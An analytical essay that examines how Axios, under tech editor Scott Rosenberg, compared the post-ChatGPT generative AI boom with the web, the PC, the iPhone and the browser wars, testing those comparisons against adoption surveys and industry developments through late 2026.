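# How Scott Rosenberg of Axios framed the generative AI boom after ChatGPT

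## Scott Rosenberg, Axios and the first weeks of ChatGPT

Scott Rosenberg is an American journalist who oversaw technology coverage at Axios, a US news site that publishes very short articles, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next three years he wrote and edited brief analyses of the boom that ChatGPT set off in generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Rosenberg and the reporters around him repeatedly compared the boom with earlier upheavals in technology, including the arrival of the web, the 1990s contest between browser makers, and the smartphone. By December 2026 enough has happened to check how well those comparisons held up.

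### From Salon to Axios

Rosenberg writes in *About Scott Rosenberg and this blog* that he made his first web pages in November 1994 for the San Francisco Free Press, which striking newspaper workers published online. A year later he left the San Francisco Examiner to help David Talbot start Salon, one of the first online magazines. He was its first technology editor and became managing editor shortly before the dot-com bubble swelled and burst. He watched the internet boom of the late 1990s from inside a company that depended on it, and he also reported on it. His author biography on Google Play, *Scott Rosenberg*, highlights his coverage of the Microsoft antitrust trial, the music-sharing service Napster and the internet bubble.

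Rosenberg then wrote two books. *Dreaming in Code* (2007) follows programmers struggling to build an open-source calendar called Chandler. Its subtitle mentions two dozen programmers, three years and 4,732 bugs, according to the encyclopedia entry *Scott Rosenberg (journalist)*. *Say Everything* (2009) is a history of blogging, which Rosenberg had himself taken up in 2002. The reviewer for Reason (2009) praised him for not confusing the web communities he knew best with blogging in general.

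The smartphone differs from the other cycles Rosenberg later invoked because phones were not his beat in the way the web had been. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, the year he left Salon. While smartphones spread, he was writing about blogs, running MediaBugs (a service through which readers could report errors in news stories) and editing Grist, an environmental news site.

Axios hired Rosenberg in 2018, as "tech editor" according to Talking Biz News. Rosenberg (2025), in *Well, hello. It's been a while*, writes that he arrived that March. The encyclopedia entry lists him as managing editor from the start, which seems to be wrong, since The Business of Content (2020), a podcast that interviewed him, still introduced him as tech editor in February 2020. He was managing editor by January 2023 and had left by December 2025, mostly, he wrote, because he was exhausted by the daily news cycle.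 His next project was a history of the web.

In *Glaze builds an archive*, Rosenberg (2026) says he wrote more than 600 articles for Axios in about seven years. He had also covered AI well before ChatGPT's release in 2022. A list of his 2017 magazine stories, which he posted on the same blog, includes an interview with the researcher Kate Crawford about AI ethics and a look inside the AI work of the software company Salesforce. It also includes a piece on Bitcoin. According to its one-line summary, people found the 1990s web easy to grasp and flocked to it, while cryptocurrency baffled even clever people. Rosenberg was already comparing new technology with the web, in this case unfavorably.

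### What a short format does to a long comparison

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity. According to Jacob Granger's *How Axios is reinventing text journalism with smart brevity* (2022), a headline, a picture and two short paragraphs fill the first screen of an article, and bold labels show the purpose of each part. The best known is "Why it matters", while "Yes, but" introduces a complication, "Flashback" some history, and "Our thought bubble" the writers' opinion. The company had found that readers spend an average of 26 seconds on an article. In a 2017 interview quoted by The Business of Content, co-founder Jim VandeHei said that nine in ten stories should either not exist or be a tenth as long.

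When Axios began sending longer newsletters on single themes in 2018, a writer in the Columbia Journalism Review complained that they read like a bunch of Axios articles stacked on top of one another.

Brevity may not matter much in news, but it does in arguments from history, because a comparison between two technologies is only as good as the similarities behind it, and a writer with only two lines will usually leave those out. Rosenberg's article of 19 December 2022 on ChatGPT and public trust is a good example. Most of it reports fears that endless machine-made text would make it impossible to know what to believe. The web version, Axios' *Chatbot's doomsday scenario for truth* (2022), opens its case against panic with a single sentence saying that earlier waves of automation, like the Industrial Revolution, brought periods of instability but left society intact.

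A reader who takes comfort from that sentence has to work out whether a program that imitates human writing is comparable to a machine that spins cotton, how long the instability lasted and who bore it, and whether "intact" is the right standard when the worry was about trust, not the collapse of society. Rosenberg may have had good answers, but the article had no room for them. Axios (2022) left the sentence out of the newsletter edition it sent the same day, and the argument is hardly weaker without it.

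The same compression also affects comparisons that the argument depends on. Axios' *The AI race is just getting started* (2023) compares OpenAI to the browser company Netscape and covers Netscape's entire rise and fall in under a hundred words. A short comparison can still be sound, but the reader cannot tell which resemblances the writer is relying on, and so cannot easily tell when the comparison has failed.

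### ChatGPT at launch

ChatGPT was a large language model with a chat window. Such a model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to an analysis that PBS published, the program takes the conversation so far, calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one as the likely next word, and repeats this until it stops.

OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Human trainers first wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned from these. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored replies, and adjusted the chatbot to produce higher-scoring ones.

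OpenAI released ChatGPT free as a "research preview" and expected little. According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted, staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days. Ina Fried, the chief technology correspondent at Axios, was the first there to write about it at length, in *New AI chatbot is scary good* (2022). Fried asked the bot for an article about itself in Axios style and found that it had no information about that style.

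### The special issue of 24 January 2023

Eight weeks after the launch, Axios devoted its morning newsletter, Axios AM, to ChatGPT. Axios (2023) credited the executive editor Aja Whitaker-Moore and Rosenberg with leading the issue, which had eight items and 1,161 words. Dan Primack wrote about Microsoft's new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, Sara Fischer about newsrooms, and Fried and Ashley Gold about what was coming, including a forecast that "the hype will get crazy". For the last item, a reader had got ChatGPT to describe itself in Smart Brevity after all, with a "Why it matters" in the right place. This took a couple of tries, fifteen minutes and some editing.

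The lead item, by Erica Pandey, Primack and Fried, opens by saying that ChatGPT had captured the public imagination in a way the technology world had not seen since the iPhone's debut in 2007. The iPhone does not come up again, even in the longer web version, Axios' *How ChatGPT became the next big thing*. Read strictly, the comparison is only about excitement, which the writers did not measure for either product. People also had to buy an iPhone, which was expensive, while anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free, so a rush of curious users was weaker evidence that they would stay. The following month, Axios' *AI revolution* (2023) made the bigger claim that generative AI was the industry's "next platform".

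Rosenberg's own item, "What it can't do", came second and was much less enthusiastic. He argued that ChatGPT could put together answers but did not "know" anything, and so had no standard for judging accuracy. It would assert with full confidence that nine women can make a baby in one month. It did not tell users where its information came from, and they had found ways around its guardrails.

The newsletter kept the list of defects but cut parts of the longer website version, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023). One was Rosenberg's observation that people also confuse fact with fiction but at least understand what the two categories are, which makes his argument specific to machines. Another was his conclusion that nobody knew whether the faults could be overcome, and that nobody in the industry looked likely to wait to find out before deploying the technology widely.

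OpenAI's launch post partly supports Rosenberg's argument. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT gave false answers partly because one stage of its training had no "source of truth" to check replies against, which is close to Rosenberg's claim that the program lacked a yardstick. But OpenAI also reported that a model trained to be more cautious would decline questions it could answer correctly. This trade-off between guessing and declining to answer is an easier problem to solve than a program with no knowledge.

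Rosenberg wrote that ChatGPT "hallucinates", or makes things up, 15% to 20% of the time, a figure he attributed only to "one expert". The expert was probably Peter Relan, chairman of Got It AI, who had given the same range a week earlier in BigDATAwire's *Hallucinations, Plagiarism, and ChatGPT* (2023). Relan offered it "roughly speaking" and did not explain what questions ChatGPT had been asked or who had marked the answers. His company was also previewing a product to catch such errors. The estimate may be right, but it is a vendor's rule of thumb about one program in January 2023 and is best treated as a historical figure.

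Leading models still make up facts in late 2026, at very different rates. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses, rather than declines to answer, on questions it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These percentages cannot be compared with Relan's, which was a share of all answers. Still, a model that declines nearly all the questions it would get wrong seems to have some way to judge its own accuracy, unless it declines a large share of all questions. Rosenberg was right that these programs make up facts and that nobody knew how far this could be fixed, but his unqualified claim that they have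 no means of judging their own accuracy has held up less well.

### Who wrote what

Axios reran its articles in its newsletters and usually named the writer in the opening lines, which is the best evidence of authorship. Rosenberg wrote the December 2022 article on trust and the January 2023 item on limits. On 6 February Axios (2023) named him as the author of a report on technology giants rewriting their product plans around chatbots. A week later it credited him with "ChatGPT's edge is that we want to believe", about the human habit of seeing a person in anything that talks. Axios' daily technology newsletter (2023) ran his review of ChatGPT's first six months under his name on 5 June. He also wrote analyses published on 20 June 2023 and 24 February 2025. He very probably wrote a piece on chatbots and misinformation too, since it led the 21 February 2023 edition of *Axios Login*, which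 Rosenberg (2023) hosted while Fried was away.

Pandey, Primack and Fried made the iPhone comparison. The "next platform" article of 17 February 2023 opened a series by the whole technology team, and nothing clearly ties Rosenberg by name to it or to the Netscape article of 12 April. It is also unclear who wrote four later analyses, dated 24 April, 13 May and 27 November 2024 and 2 June 2025. It is safer to attribute all six to Axios. Rosenberg ran the desk and may have edited or even written some of them, but editors often approve arguments they would not make themselves.

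Rosenberg wrote in July 2026 that he had "largely been a gen-AI skeptic since ChatGPT's advent". He had been asking chatbots since 2023 to build an archive of his Axios articles, and for a long time they failed miserably. A tool called Glaze had just managed it, with about an hour of debugging, and he gave it full credit. The same mix of doubt and fairness is clear in "What it can't do", but harder to find in the item that ran above it, where his colleagues called the new technology "awe-inducing — and terrifying".

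## Platform shifts and the speed of adoption

In February 2023, Axios called generative AI the technology industry's "next platform". It had to explain the word, because on social media a platform had come to mean a stage for users to speak from. In the wider industry, a platform is a technology, such as the PC, the web or the smartphone, on which other products and businesses can be built. A platform shift is the move of users, developers and money from one platform to a new one.

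Axios listed three signs of a new platform: users rush to try the technology and stay with it, entrepreneurs keep finding new applications, and companies have not worked out how to make money from it but are confident they will. According to Axios, the PC, the internet and the iPhone all fit this description.

### Testing the signs

The PC and the iPhone do not fully fit this description, which includes confidence in profits that nobody can yet explain. IBM charged for its PC from the start, in August 1981, and Apple charged at least $499 for the first iPhone, so neither company was waiting to discover a source of revenue. Such confidence was more typical of the early web and of the metaverse, Mark Zuckerberg's plan for shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Since the metaverse showed this sign and the iPhone did not, it is of little use for predicting which technologies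 will succeed.

The other signs are better but can appear late. Apple did not open its App Store to outside developers until July 2008, a year after the iPhone went on sale, so anyone who judged the phone in 2007 by the number of new applications would have underrated it. PCs also spread slowly. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), only 20% of working-age Americans used a PC three years after IBM launched its model, and 66% did after twenty years.

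The metaverse failed mainly because users did not come. The newsletter that carried Rosenberg's *ChatGPT's edge is that we want to believe* (2023) also included a report by Alex Fitzpatrick on layoffs in the industry's most experimental projects. Microsoft was cutting jobs on its HoloLens headset team, and Meta was trimming its metaverse department.

Axios named blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, alongside the metaverse as a candidate that had not yet delivered. The software veteran Dare Obasanjo, whom Axios quoted, probably had something like it in mind when he said that a real revolution is "not ten years of trying to find use cases". Blockchain is a harder case because, on a loose reading, it passes every test. Many people bought coins and kept them, and entrepreneurs proposed many applications. But a proposed application matters only if people adopt it, and owning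 a coin in the hope that its price will rise is weak evidence of adoption.

The best early evidence of this kind for generative AI came from programming. Axios reported GitHub's figure that its Copilot assistant helped create nearly half of new code, although the figure covered only programmers who used Copilot. In February 2023, when ChatGPT was eleven weeks old, it was impossible to know whether ordinary users would stay.

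### Seven billion smartphones

Axios drew on an argument by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who had warned Bill Gates about the internet in 1994. Sinofsky wrote that large language models could be a platform shift because they were the first technical advance with the potential to "seamlessly deploy" across seven billion smartphones. People could use ChatGPT on the phones and computers they already had, while the metaverse required a new headset.

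The economist David Deming later gave much the same explanation in the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*. He said that computers and the internet were "base layers" and that without them nobody could have adopted generative AI so easily.

This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the speed of adoption as evidence of a platform shift. If AI spread quickly because phones were everywhere, its growth partly reflects the reach of phones. In *After the ChatGPT Moment*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared how quickly ChatGPT and other products reached 100 million users. The products it found most likely to have beaten ChatGPT's record were the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads. Both were phone apps that spread extremely fast, but neither became a foundation for a new generation of businesses.

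Axios also observed that platforms had emerged on a "very roughly once-a-decade rhythm". The IBM PC dates from 1981, the commercial internet from 1995, the iPhone from 2007 and ChatGPT from 2022, which gives gaps of about fourteen, twelve and fifteen years. Adding social media or cloud computing would bring the average closer to ten, but then the rhythm depends on which technologies one counts. It also doesn't show which technology will be the next platform, since blockchain and the metaverse arrived at about the right time too. Sinofsky said that the industry had been "pining" for a platform shift for about ten years, which could just as easily lead people to see one that isn't there.

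### Fourteen percent of American adults

Rosenberg (2023) made a more testable claim in *ChatGPT's wild six-month ride* on 5 June 2023. He wrote that only 14% of US adults had tried ChatGPT, but that this meant people had embraced it faster in six months than they had the iPhone or the web browser. He gave no figures for the iPhone or the browser.

The 14% came from Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023). Pew surveyed 10,701 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and counted anyone who had used ChatGPT for entertainment, to learn something or for work. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) equates 65% of American adults with 175.5 million people, which implies about 270 million adults in 2026. There were slightly fewer adults in 2023, so 14% was roughly 37 million people.

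Apple announced its millionth iPhone sale 74 days after the launch, and Steve Jobs put the total at four million after 200 days. Pew did its survey between 13 and 19 March, when ChatGPT was about fifteen weeks old. By then, about nine times as many Americans had tried ChatGPT as people worldwide had bought an iPhone in almost twice the time. Rosenberg spoke of six months, so he understated his case.

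The comparison with the web is rougher, because it is hard to choose a starting date for the web. The St. Louis Fed counts from April 1995, when the US government's research network stopped carrying the internet's main traffic and left it to commercial networks, and puts internet use at about 20% two years later. Many people were already online by April 1995, so this date makes adoption look faster than it was. Counting from 1993, when the Mosaic browser appeared, would make the web look slower, but ChatGPT was ahead using either date.

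Rosenberg's numbers therefore hold up, but ChatGPT was free to try and the iPhone was not, so it is fairer to compare the iPhone's early buyers with people who paid for ChatGPT. OpenAI began selling subscriptions in February 2023, and Epoch AI, relying on press reports, puts the number of paying users at six million in January 2024. Jobs announced in June 2008 that Apple had sold six million iPhones, also a little over eleven months after sales began. The comparison is inexact because the ChatGPT figure counts current subscribers while the iPhone figure counts all sales to date, and OpenAI was selling in many more countries, at $20 a month. Still, ChatGPT's huge lead over the iPhone seems to disappear when only paying customers are counted.

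### What the later surveys measured

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) made a much more careful comparison. In 1984 the US government had asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The economists asked the same question about generative AI and added one about use outside work. They surveyed about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and slightly more in November. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample, but the economists weighted the answers to match the working-age population and got similar results from a second panel.

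The economists found that 39% used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took about five years to reach that level, and the PC about twelve. Adoption at work was only slightly faster than it had been for the PC. About a quarter of workers used generative AI in 2024, and about a quarter had used computers in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC. Most of the difference came from use outside work, where people had needed to buy expensive hardware to use a PC but could use a chatbot for free. The economists suggest cost as a reason for the gap.

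These figures are less precise than they look. The economists first published an adoption rate of 39.4% for August 2024, but they have since revised the figure from that survey to 44.6% in the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. They also first found that generative AI spread at work as fast as the PC, but in the version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in the journal Management Science in 2026, they found that it spread faster. The comparisons also depend on the starting date. Epoch AI considers counting from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which would add about two years and bring generative AI's adoption speed close to the internet's.

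Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had a different objection. He called the paper a "hype case study" because the 40% would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a limerick once in the past month, Goldman (2024) reported in *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption*. Only one worker in nine used generative AI every workday, and it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan wrote that this was "a glacial pace of adoption" compared with what AI's boosters had predicted. He added that people who had spent thousands of dollars on early PCs were not using them just once a month.

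The limerick is a weaker objection than it sounds. The St. Louis Fed reported that almost one in three respondents to the same August survey had used generative AI in the previous week, so about four-fifths of the users were using it more than once a month. The 1984 question also set no minimum amount of use. Narayanan's point about hours is much stronger, because even the economists' raised estimate put generative AI use at only 1% to 7% of work hours.

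In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report that the share of working-age adults using generative AI had risen to 62% by May 2026, and that 45% of workers used it for their jobs. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use it in four out of five occupations, but the share exceeds 70% in only about one occupation in six, and for no single task. Average weekly hours among people who use it at work have been flat since late 2024. Earlier users may still have increased their hours, since light users who joined later would pull the average down.

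Epoch AI's data point to faster growth in regular use. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports a March poll of 2,021 adults by Ipsos and Epoch AI. Half had used an AI service in the past week, and 16% of those, or 8% of all adults, had done so nearly every day. By August, 19% of adults were using AI at least six days a week, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (2026). This partly answers Narayanan, although the polls count days of use, not hours. The trend is also hard to track after August, because the top answer in the October survey in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) was "5 or more days".

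Estimates of regular use depend on how pollsters ask about it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February 2026 and found that about a quarter used chatbots daily, three times Epoch AI's near-daily figure for March. Pew asked how often people use chatbots, and people may well round up when describing their habits. Epoch AI and Ipsos asked about a particular week. In the same month, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. If "staying with it" means regular use, most people who had tried AI did not yet fit Axios' description.

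Adoption among older people is perhaps the best check on Rosenberg's comparison, since they are seldom the first to try new technology. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that about 34% of people aged 65 and over had used an AI service in the past week, three years after ChatGPT's release. Internet use among older Americans reached that level around 2007, about twelve years after the internet opened to commercial traffic. Their smartphone ownership reached it in 2015 or 2016, eight or nine years after the first iPhone. Using a free service weekly is easier than buying a phone, but AI users are no longer just curious early adopters.

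### The Eliza effect

On 13 February 2023, Rosenberg had offered another reason for ChatGPT's rise. Besides the advances in programming, he credited "the primordial wiring of our brains". He argued that people are so good at recognising other people that they see them where there are none, as when they see a face in two dots and a circle. Users likewise see a person in a program that converses, even when they know it is code.

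This tendency is called the Eliza effect, after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in 1966. Eliza asked open-ended questions, as a therapist would, and users soon began telling it about their feelings. Weizenbaum, whose family had fled Nazi Germany, spent the rest of his career warning about AI in the hands of powerful companies and governments. Rosenberg's recent example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's LaMDA program was sentient. Lemoine's colleagues disagreed, and sceptical experts attributed his belief to the Eliza effect. Rosenberg thought that users "inevitably" come to feel that they are with a fellow being, but the colleagues' reaction suggests that the strength of this feeling varies a good deal from person to person.

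Rosenberg described the Eliza effect as part of what was driving the hype, which is plausible for the first months. The effect explains the excitement of an early conversation with ChatGPT better than it explains how people use chatbots now. Gottfried and colleagues found that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% of workers use them for tasks at work. One in ten use them for emotional support, and fewer for companionship. Epoch AI likewise concluded that most people treat these programs as a better search engine and a writing aid. The Eliza effect can hardly be the main reason people keep using chatbots, but it could still contribute, since someone looking up a fact may trust an answer more because it sounds like a person's. None of these surveys measured that.

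Character.ai comes closest to a direct test, because its whole product is conversation with invented personalities. In June 2023, in the same newsletter as Rosenberg's six-month review, Ryan Heath reported that its users spent more time with it on average than ChatGPT's users did with ChatGPT. So the effect seems strong for the people who want it, but they have remained a minority. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and at most about one in ten used Character.ai.

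## Competition and the comparison with the browser wars

ChatGPT's popularity alarmed companies much larger than OpenAI. In a report for Axios on 6 February 2023, Rosenberg described how each was responding. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was furthest along. It had just added ChatGPT-based meeting notes to Teams, and observers expected its search engine, Bing, to be next. Google had pioneered a key part of the technology but had held back its chatbots because it worried about accuracy and bias. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reportedly declared a "code red".

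The other giants had less to show. Meta had demonstrated two language programs, Blenderbot and Galactica, and critics had panned both. An Amazon lawyer had warned employees not to share company information with ChatGPT. Apple's Tim Cook said AI could change almost everything the company did, but his examples, detecting heart rhythms and car crashes, seemed to have little to do with generative AI.

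Rosenberg expected the industry's "herd mentality" to make it overshoot, as it usually did. Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) reported that by November all five tech giants had begun to reorganize around generative AI. Google had turned DeepMind from a research group into a product unit, and Meta was giving its models away so that no rival could control AI as Apple and Google controlled the smartphone. With such companies competing for its market, OpenAI looked vulnerable, and Axios used the history of Netscape to explain why.

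### Netscape's rise and fall

Jim Clark and Marc Andreessen founded Netscape in 1994 and released its browser, Navigator, that December. Navigator brought the web to the general public, and the company's share offering in August 1995 began the dot-com era. Microsoft released Internet Explorer the same month. Rosenberg gives his fullest account of what followed in Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born*, published in February 2025. Internet Explorer was a flop at first, but Microsoft gradually improved it and built it into Windows, so most people with a PC no longer needed to get a browser elsewhere. The US Justice Department sued Microsoft under antitrust law in May 1998, too late for Netscape, which agreed to sell itself to the online service AOL that November.

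Microsoft later lost its lead too. Mozilla, which grew out of Netscape's code, drew users away with Firefox, and Google introduced Chrome, now by far the most popular browser, in 2008. But by the time Google took the lead, smartphones had arrived and people were starting to reach the internet through apps, so leading the browser market seemed to be losing its value.

### What Axios concluded from Netscape

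Before Axios used the parallel, Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, had put Navigator among the rare products that take a technology from specialists to everyone else. Kahn was comparing launches. To predict what would happen to OpenAI, Axios needed several further resemblances, most of which it left unstated. The chatbot had to be a gateway like the browser, so that controlling it would bring power over other businesses. Users had to be able to switch easily for a latecomer to win them over. The latecomer also had to own something people already used, to which it could attach its rival product.

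All of this was plausible in 2023. Anyone could open a different chatbot in a new tab, and Google and Microsoft could add one to their search engines, operating systems and office software.

On 12 April 2023, Axios concluded that OpenAI's early lead did not guarantee long-term success. A few examples of failed first movers are enough to support this modest claim, but not to show that first movers usually fail. The iPhone, Axios' other favorite comparison, suggests that an early lead can last. Apple opened the mass market for touchscreen phones in 2007 and was still the most valuable technology company in late 2023.

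The same article made the bolder claim that the fight was already "a battle among superpowers" and that readers should not expect a startup to beat them. Netscape's defeat by Microsoft fits this claim well. Axios' other examples, the social networks Friendster and MySpace, show that leads are insecure, but they fit the claim badly because Facebook, which overtook MySpace, was a younger and initially smaller startup.

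Rosenberg took a different lesson from the web. On 5 June 2023 he noted in Axios that Google did not yet exist at the equivalent stage of the web's rise. In February 2025 he said explicitly that there was a good possibility that the company behind the winning chatbot had yet to be founded. He left room for other outcomes, including a win by OpenAI or one of the giants.

It is hard to hold both views with much confidence. If size and existing products decide the contest, a company founded in 2027 has little hope. A good chance for such a company would mean that being Google or Microsoft in 2023 was less of an advantage than Axios had supposed. Browser history seems to support both views only because the winner changed over time. In 1998 it was Microsoft, already a giant, and by the 2010s it was Google, which had not existed when the contest began.

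Even the later date fits Rosenberg's comparison poorly. Google was ten years old and already a giant when it released Chrome, and it could advertise the browser on its own search page, much as Microsoft had used Windows to promote Internet Explorer. Google had grown powerful through search, not through the browser market that Netscape and Microsoft had fought over. So browser history is better evidence that a new company can grow in a neighboring market than that it can win the contested market from nothing. If AI follows the same path, the next company to grow as Google did may now be working on something other than a better chatbot.

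The comparison may also match ChatGPT to the wrong stage of the internet's history. Before the web, people went online through closed services such as CompuServe and AOL, which connected poorly to anything outside them. Chatbots were similarly limited when they could answer questions but do little on other companies' websites. If ChatGPT is closer to AOL than to Navigator, the counterpart of the browser may not have appeared yet. That would help Rosenberg's argument but also make it harder to test.

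### Computing power and its owners

Netscape's users ran Navigator on their own computers, so each extra user cost the company very little. OpenAI has to run its models in data centers and pay for computing whenever someone asks ChatGPT a question. Training a new model costs far more. Axios saw this as OpenAI's biggest obstacle, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled most of the cloud computing it needed.

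OpenAI got its computing power from Microsoft. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly added $10 billion in early 2023, and industry insiders believed most of this came as credits for Microsoft's cloud. In the 1990s, Microsoft had set out to cut off Netscape's "air supply", a phrase from the antitrust case. Axios thought Microsoft was unlikely to do the same to OpenAI, but only because OpenAI was "effectively acting as an arm of Microsoft".

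The alliance was less one-sided than this implied, because Microsoft came to depend on OpenAI's models for its own products. By June 2025 the two were quarreling. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, by the analyst Ben Thompson, describes OpenAI threatening to make antitrust complaints unless Microsoft gave up rights to future profits and accepted OpenAI's restructuring. Thompson thought Microsoft still had most of the leverage, but the threat suggests that OpenAI was acting independently.

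High costs should favor rich companies. In March 2023, Axios' *The generative AI arms race is just starting*, by Dan Primack with reporting from Fried and Rosenberg, suggested that this contest could be more "winner-take-all" than earlier ones. Startups would build on Microsoft's and Google's models and cloud services, then hope that a giant would buy them.

This was half right. Startups do rely on the giants' clouds, and the cost of entry kept out nearly everyone, but several startups raised enough from investors to train leading models of their own. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, had raised roughly $14 billion by November 2024. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, raised about $11 billion in 2024 alone.

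### Search wars and a triathlon

On 13 May 2024, Axios' *Tech's AI answer war heats up* compared the contest with another precedent, the search wars of the early internet, which Google had won. This is arguably a better match, since people ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into a search engine. It also makes Google the incumbent with a business to lose, whereas in the browser wars it was the late winner.

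According to the article, Google defended its search business by paying Apple more than $20 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search provider, and it still made a large profit on the deal. Apple had never really entered the search wars, yet it had become the most valuable company in the United States. A company can therefore do very well out of a contest by controlling the place where others must compete. The Netscape story leaves out this possibility.

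Axios ended the article by predicting that the next four weeks of developers' conferences would clarify how the struggle would play out over the next two years, but they did not. The article never mentions Anthropic, but two years later, in April 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described Anthropic as having taken the lead from Google, which had taken it from OpenAI.

By 27 November 2024, Axios (2024) was describing the competition as a "triathlon" rather than a single race, with contests to build the best models, to win customers, and to build the infrastructure that both require. OpenAI still led in models, though by less than before. It had more than 200 million weekly ChatGPT users but depended heavily on Microsoft for computing. Google had competitive models and could offer them to billions of people through search and Android phones. Anthropic had models that rivaled OpenAI's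 and the support of Amazon's cloud, but far fewer users.

This is the most useful of Axios' accounts because it lets different companies lead at different things. Its weakness is that "customers" covers two separate markets. A person who chats with a free assistant and a bank that pays for a model to write code want different things, and in 2026 they often chose different companies. "Triathlon" is also slightly misleading, because the times in a triathlon add up to one result, but Axios thought there was more than one way to win.

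### Other uses of the parallel

In a spring 2025 article about web browsers, the Columbia Journalism Review quoted Rosenberg's warning that platform shifts "take a long time to unfold". A US judge had found that Google had illegally monopolized search, and the Justice Department wanted the company to sell Chrome, which had over 66% of the browser market. OpenAI, Yahoo and the AI search company Perplexity all said they would be interested in buying it. A Yahoo executive testified that about 60% of search queries start in a browser's search bar.

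The judge did not order a sale of Chrome, and Palazzolo reported in *AI Agenda* that OpenAI released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Rosenberg had written that Google's victory with Chrome "didn't seem to matter as much" once smartphones arrived, but AI companies plainly thought in 2025 that controlling a browser mattered again.

Others compared OpenAI to Netscape to predict that it would fail. The investor Michael Burry wrote that "OpenAI is the next Netscape, doomed and hemorrhaging cash," according to AFP's *Will OpenAI be the next tech giant or next Netscape?* (2025). TechRadar's *Why OpenAI could become the next Netscape* is more careful. It asks which company is today's Microsoft, because the company that owns the default often wins. Microsoft itself would have been an odd answer in 2023, when it was OpenAI's partner, and Google is the better candidate.

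### OpenAI after four years

Axios was right that OpenAI's lead was insecure. Kahn (2024) reported that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual review of AI had found that the lead had largely eroded by October 2024. By April 2026, some large businesses were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. The comparison with browsers had assumed that users could do the same.

OpenAI's position in December 2026 is weak in some respects. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Annualized revenue is a rough measure that projects revenue from a recent period over a full year, and OpenAI would not explain how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening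 Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter.

Insiders blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that can be only part of the explanation, because revenue had already been flat for well over a month when OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Competition probably matters more. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

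Even so, OpenAI's position differs from Netscape's. ChatGPT turned four on 30 November 2026. Netscape had just agreed to be bought when Navigator was almost that age, whereas OpenAI had more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users and was planning a share offering in 2027. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI could lose its lead without collapsing, though Burry may yet be right about the cash, since the company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026.

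### Giants and startups in late 2026

Google has come closest to repeating what Microsoft did with Internet Explorer. It started behind, improved its product and put it where people already were. The Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year to pass one billion (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The search business that chatbots threatened has also kept growing. Search revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), and Pichai said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Alphabet, Google's parent, made $40.58 billion in operating profit that quarter, so it can afford to give Gemini away for a long time.

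Axios noted in November 2023 that Google's internal work on generative AI had been as good as OpenAI's or better before ChatGPT came out. Google differs in this respect from the Microsoft of 1995. It was late because it had been cautious about releasing this work, and that caution may have been easier to fix than a lack of expertise.

Google's success has not extended to incumbents in general. Of the five companies that Axios called superpowers or likely contenders in April 2023, only Google had one of the strongest models in late 2026. Thompson called Apple's AI effort a "debacle" in 2025, and judged that Meta's models were falling behind even as Zuckerberg offered researchers hundreds of millions of dollars.

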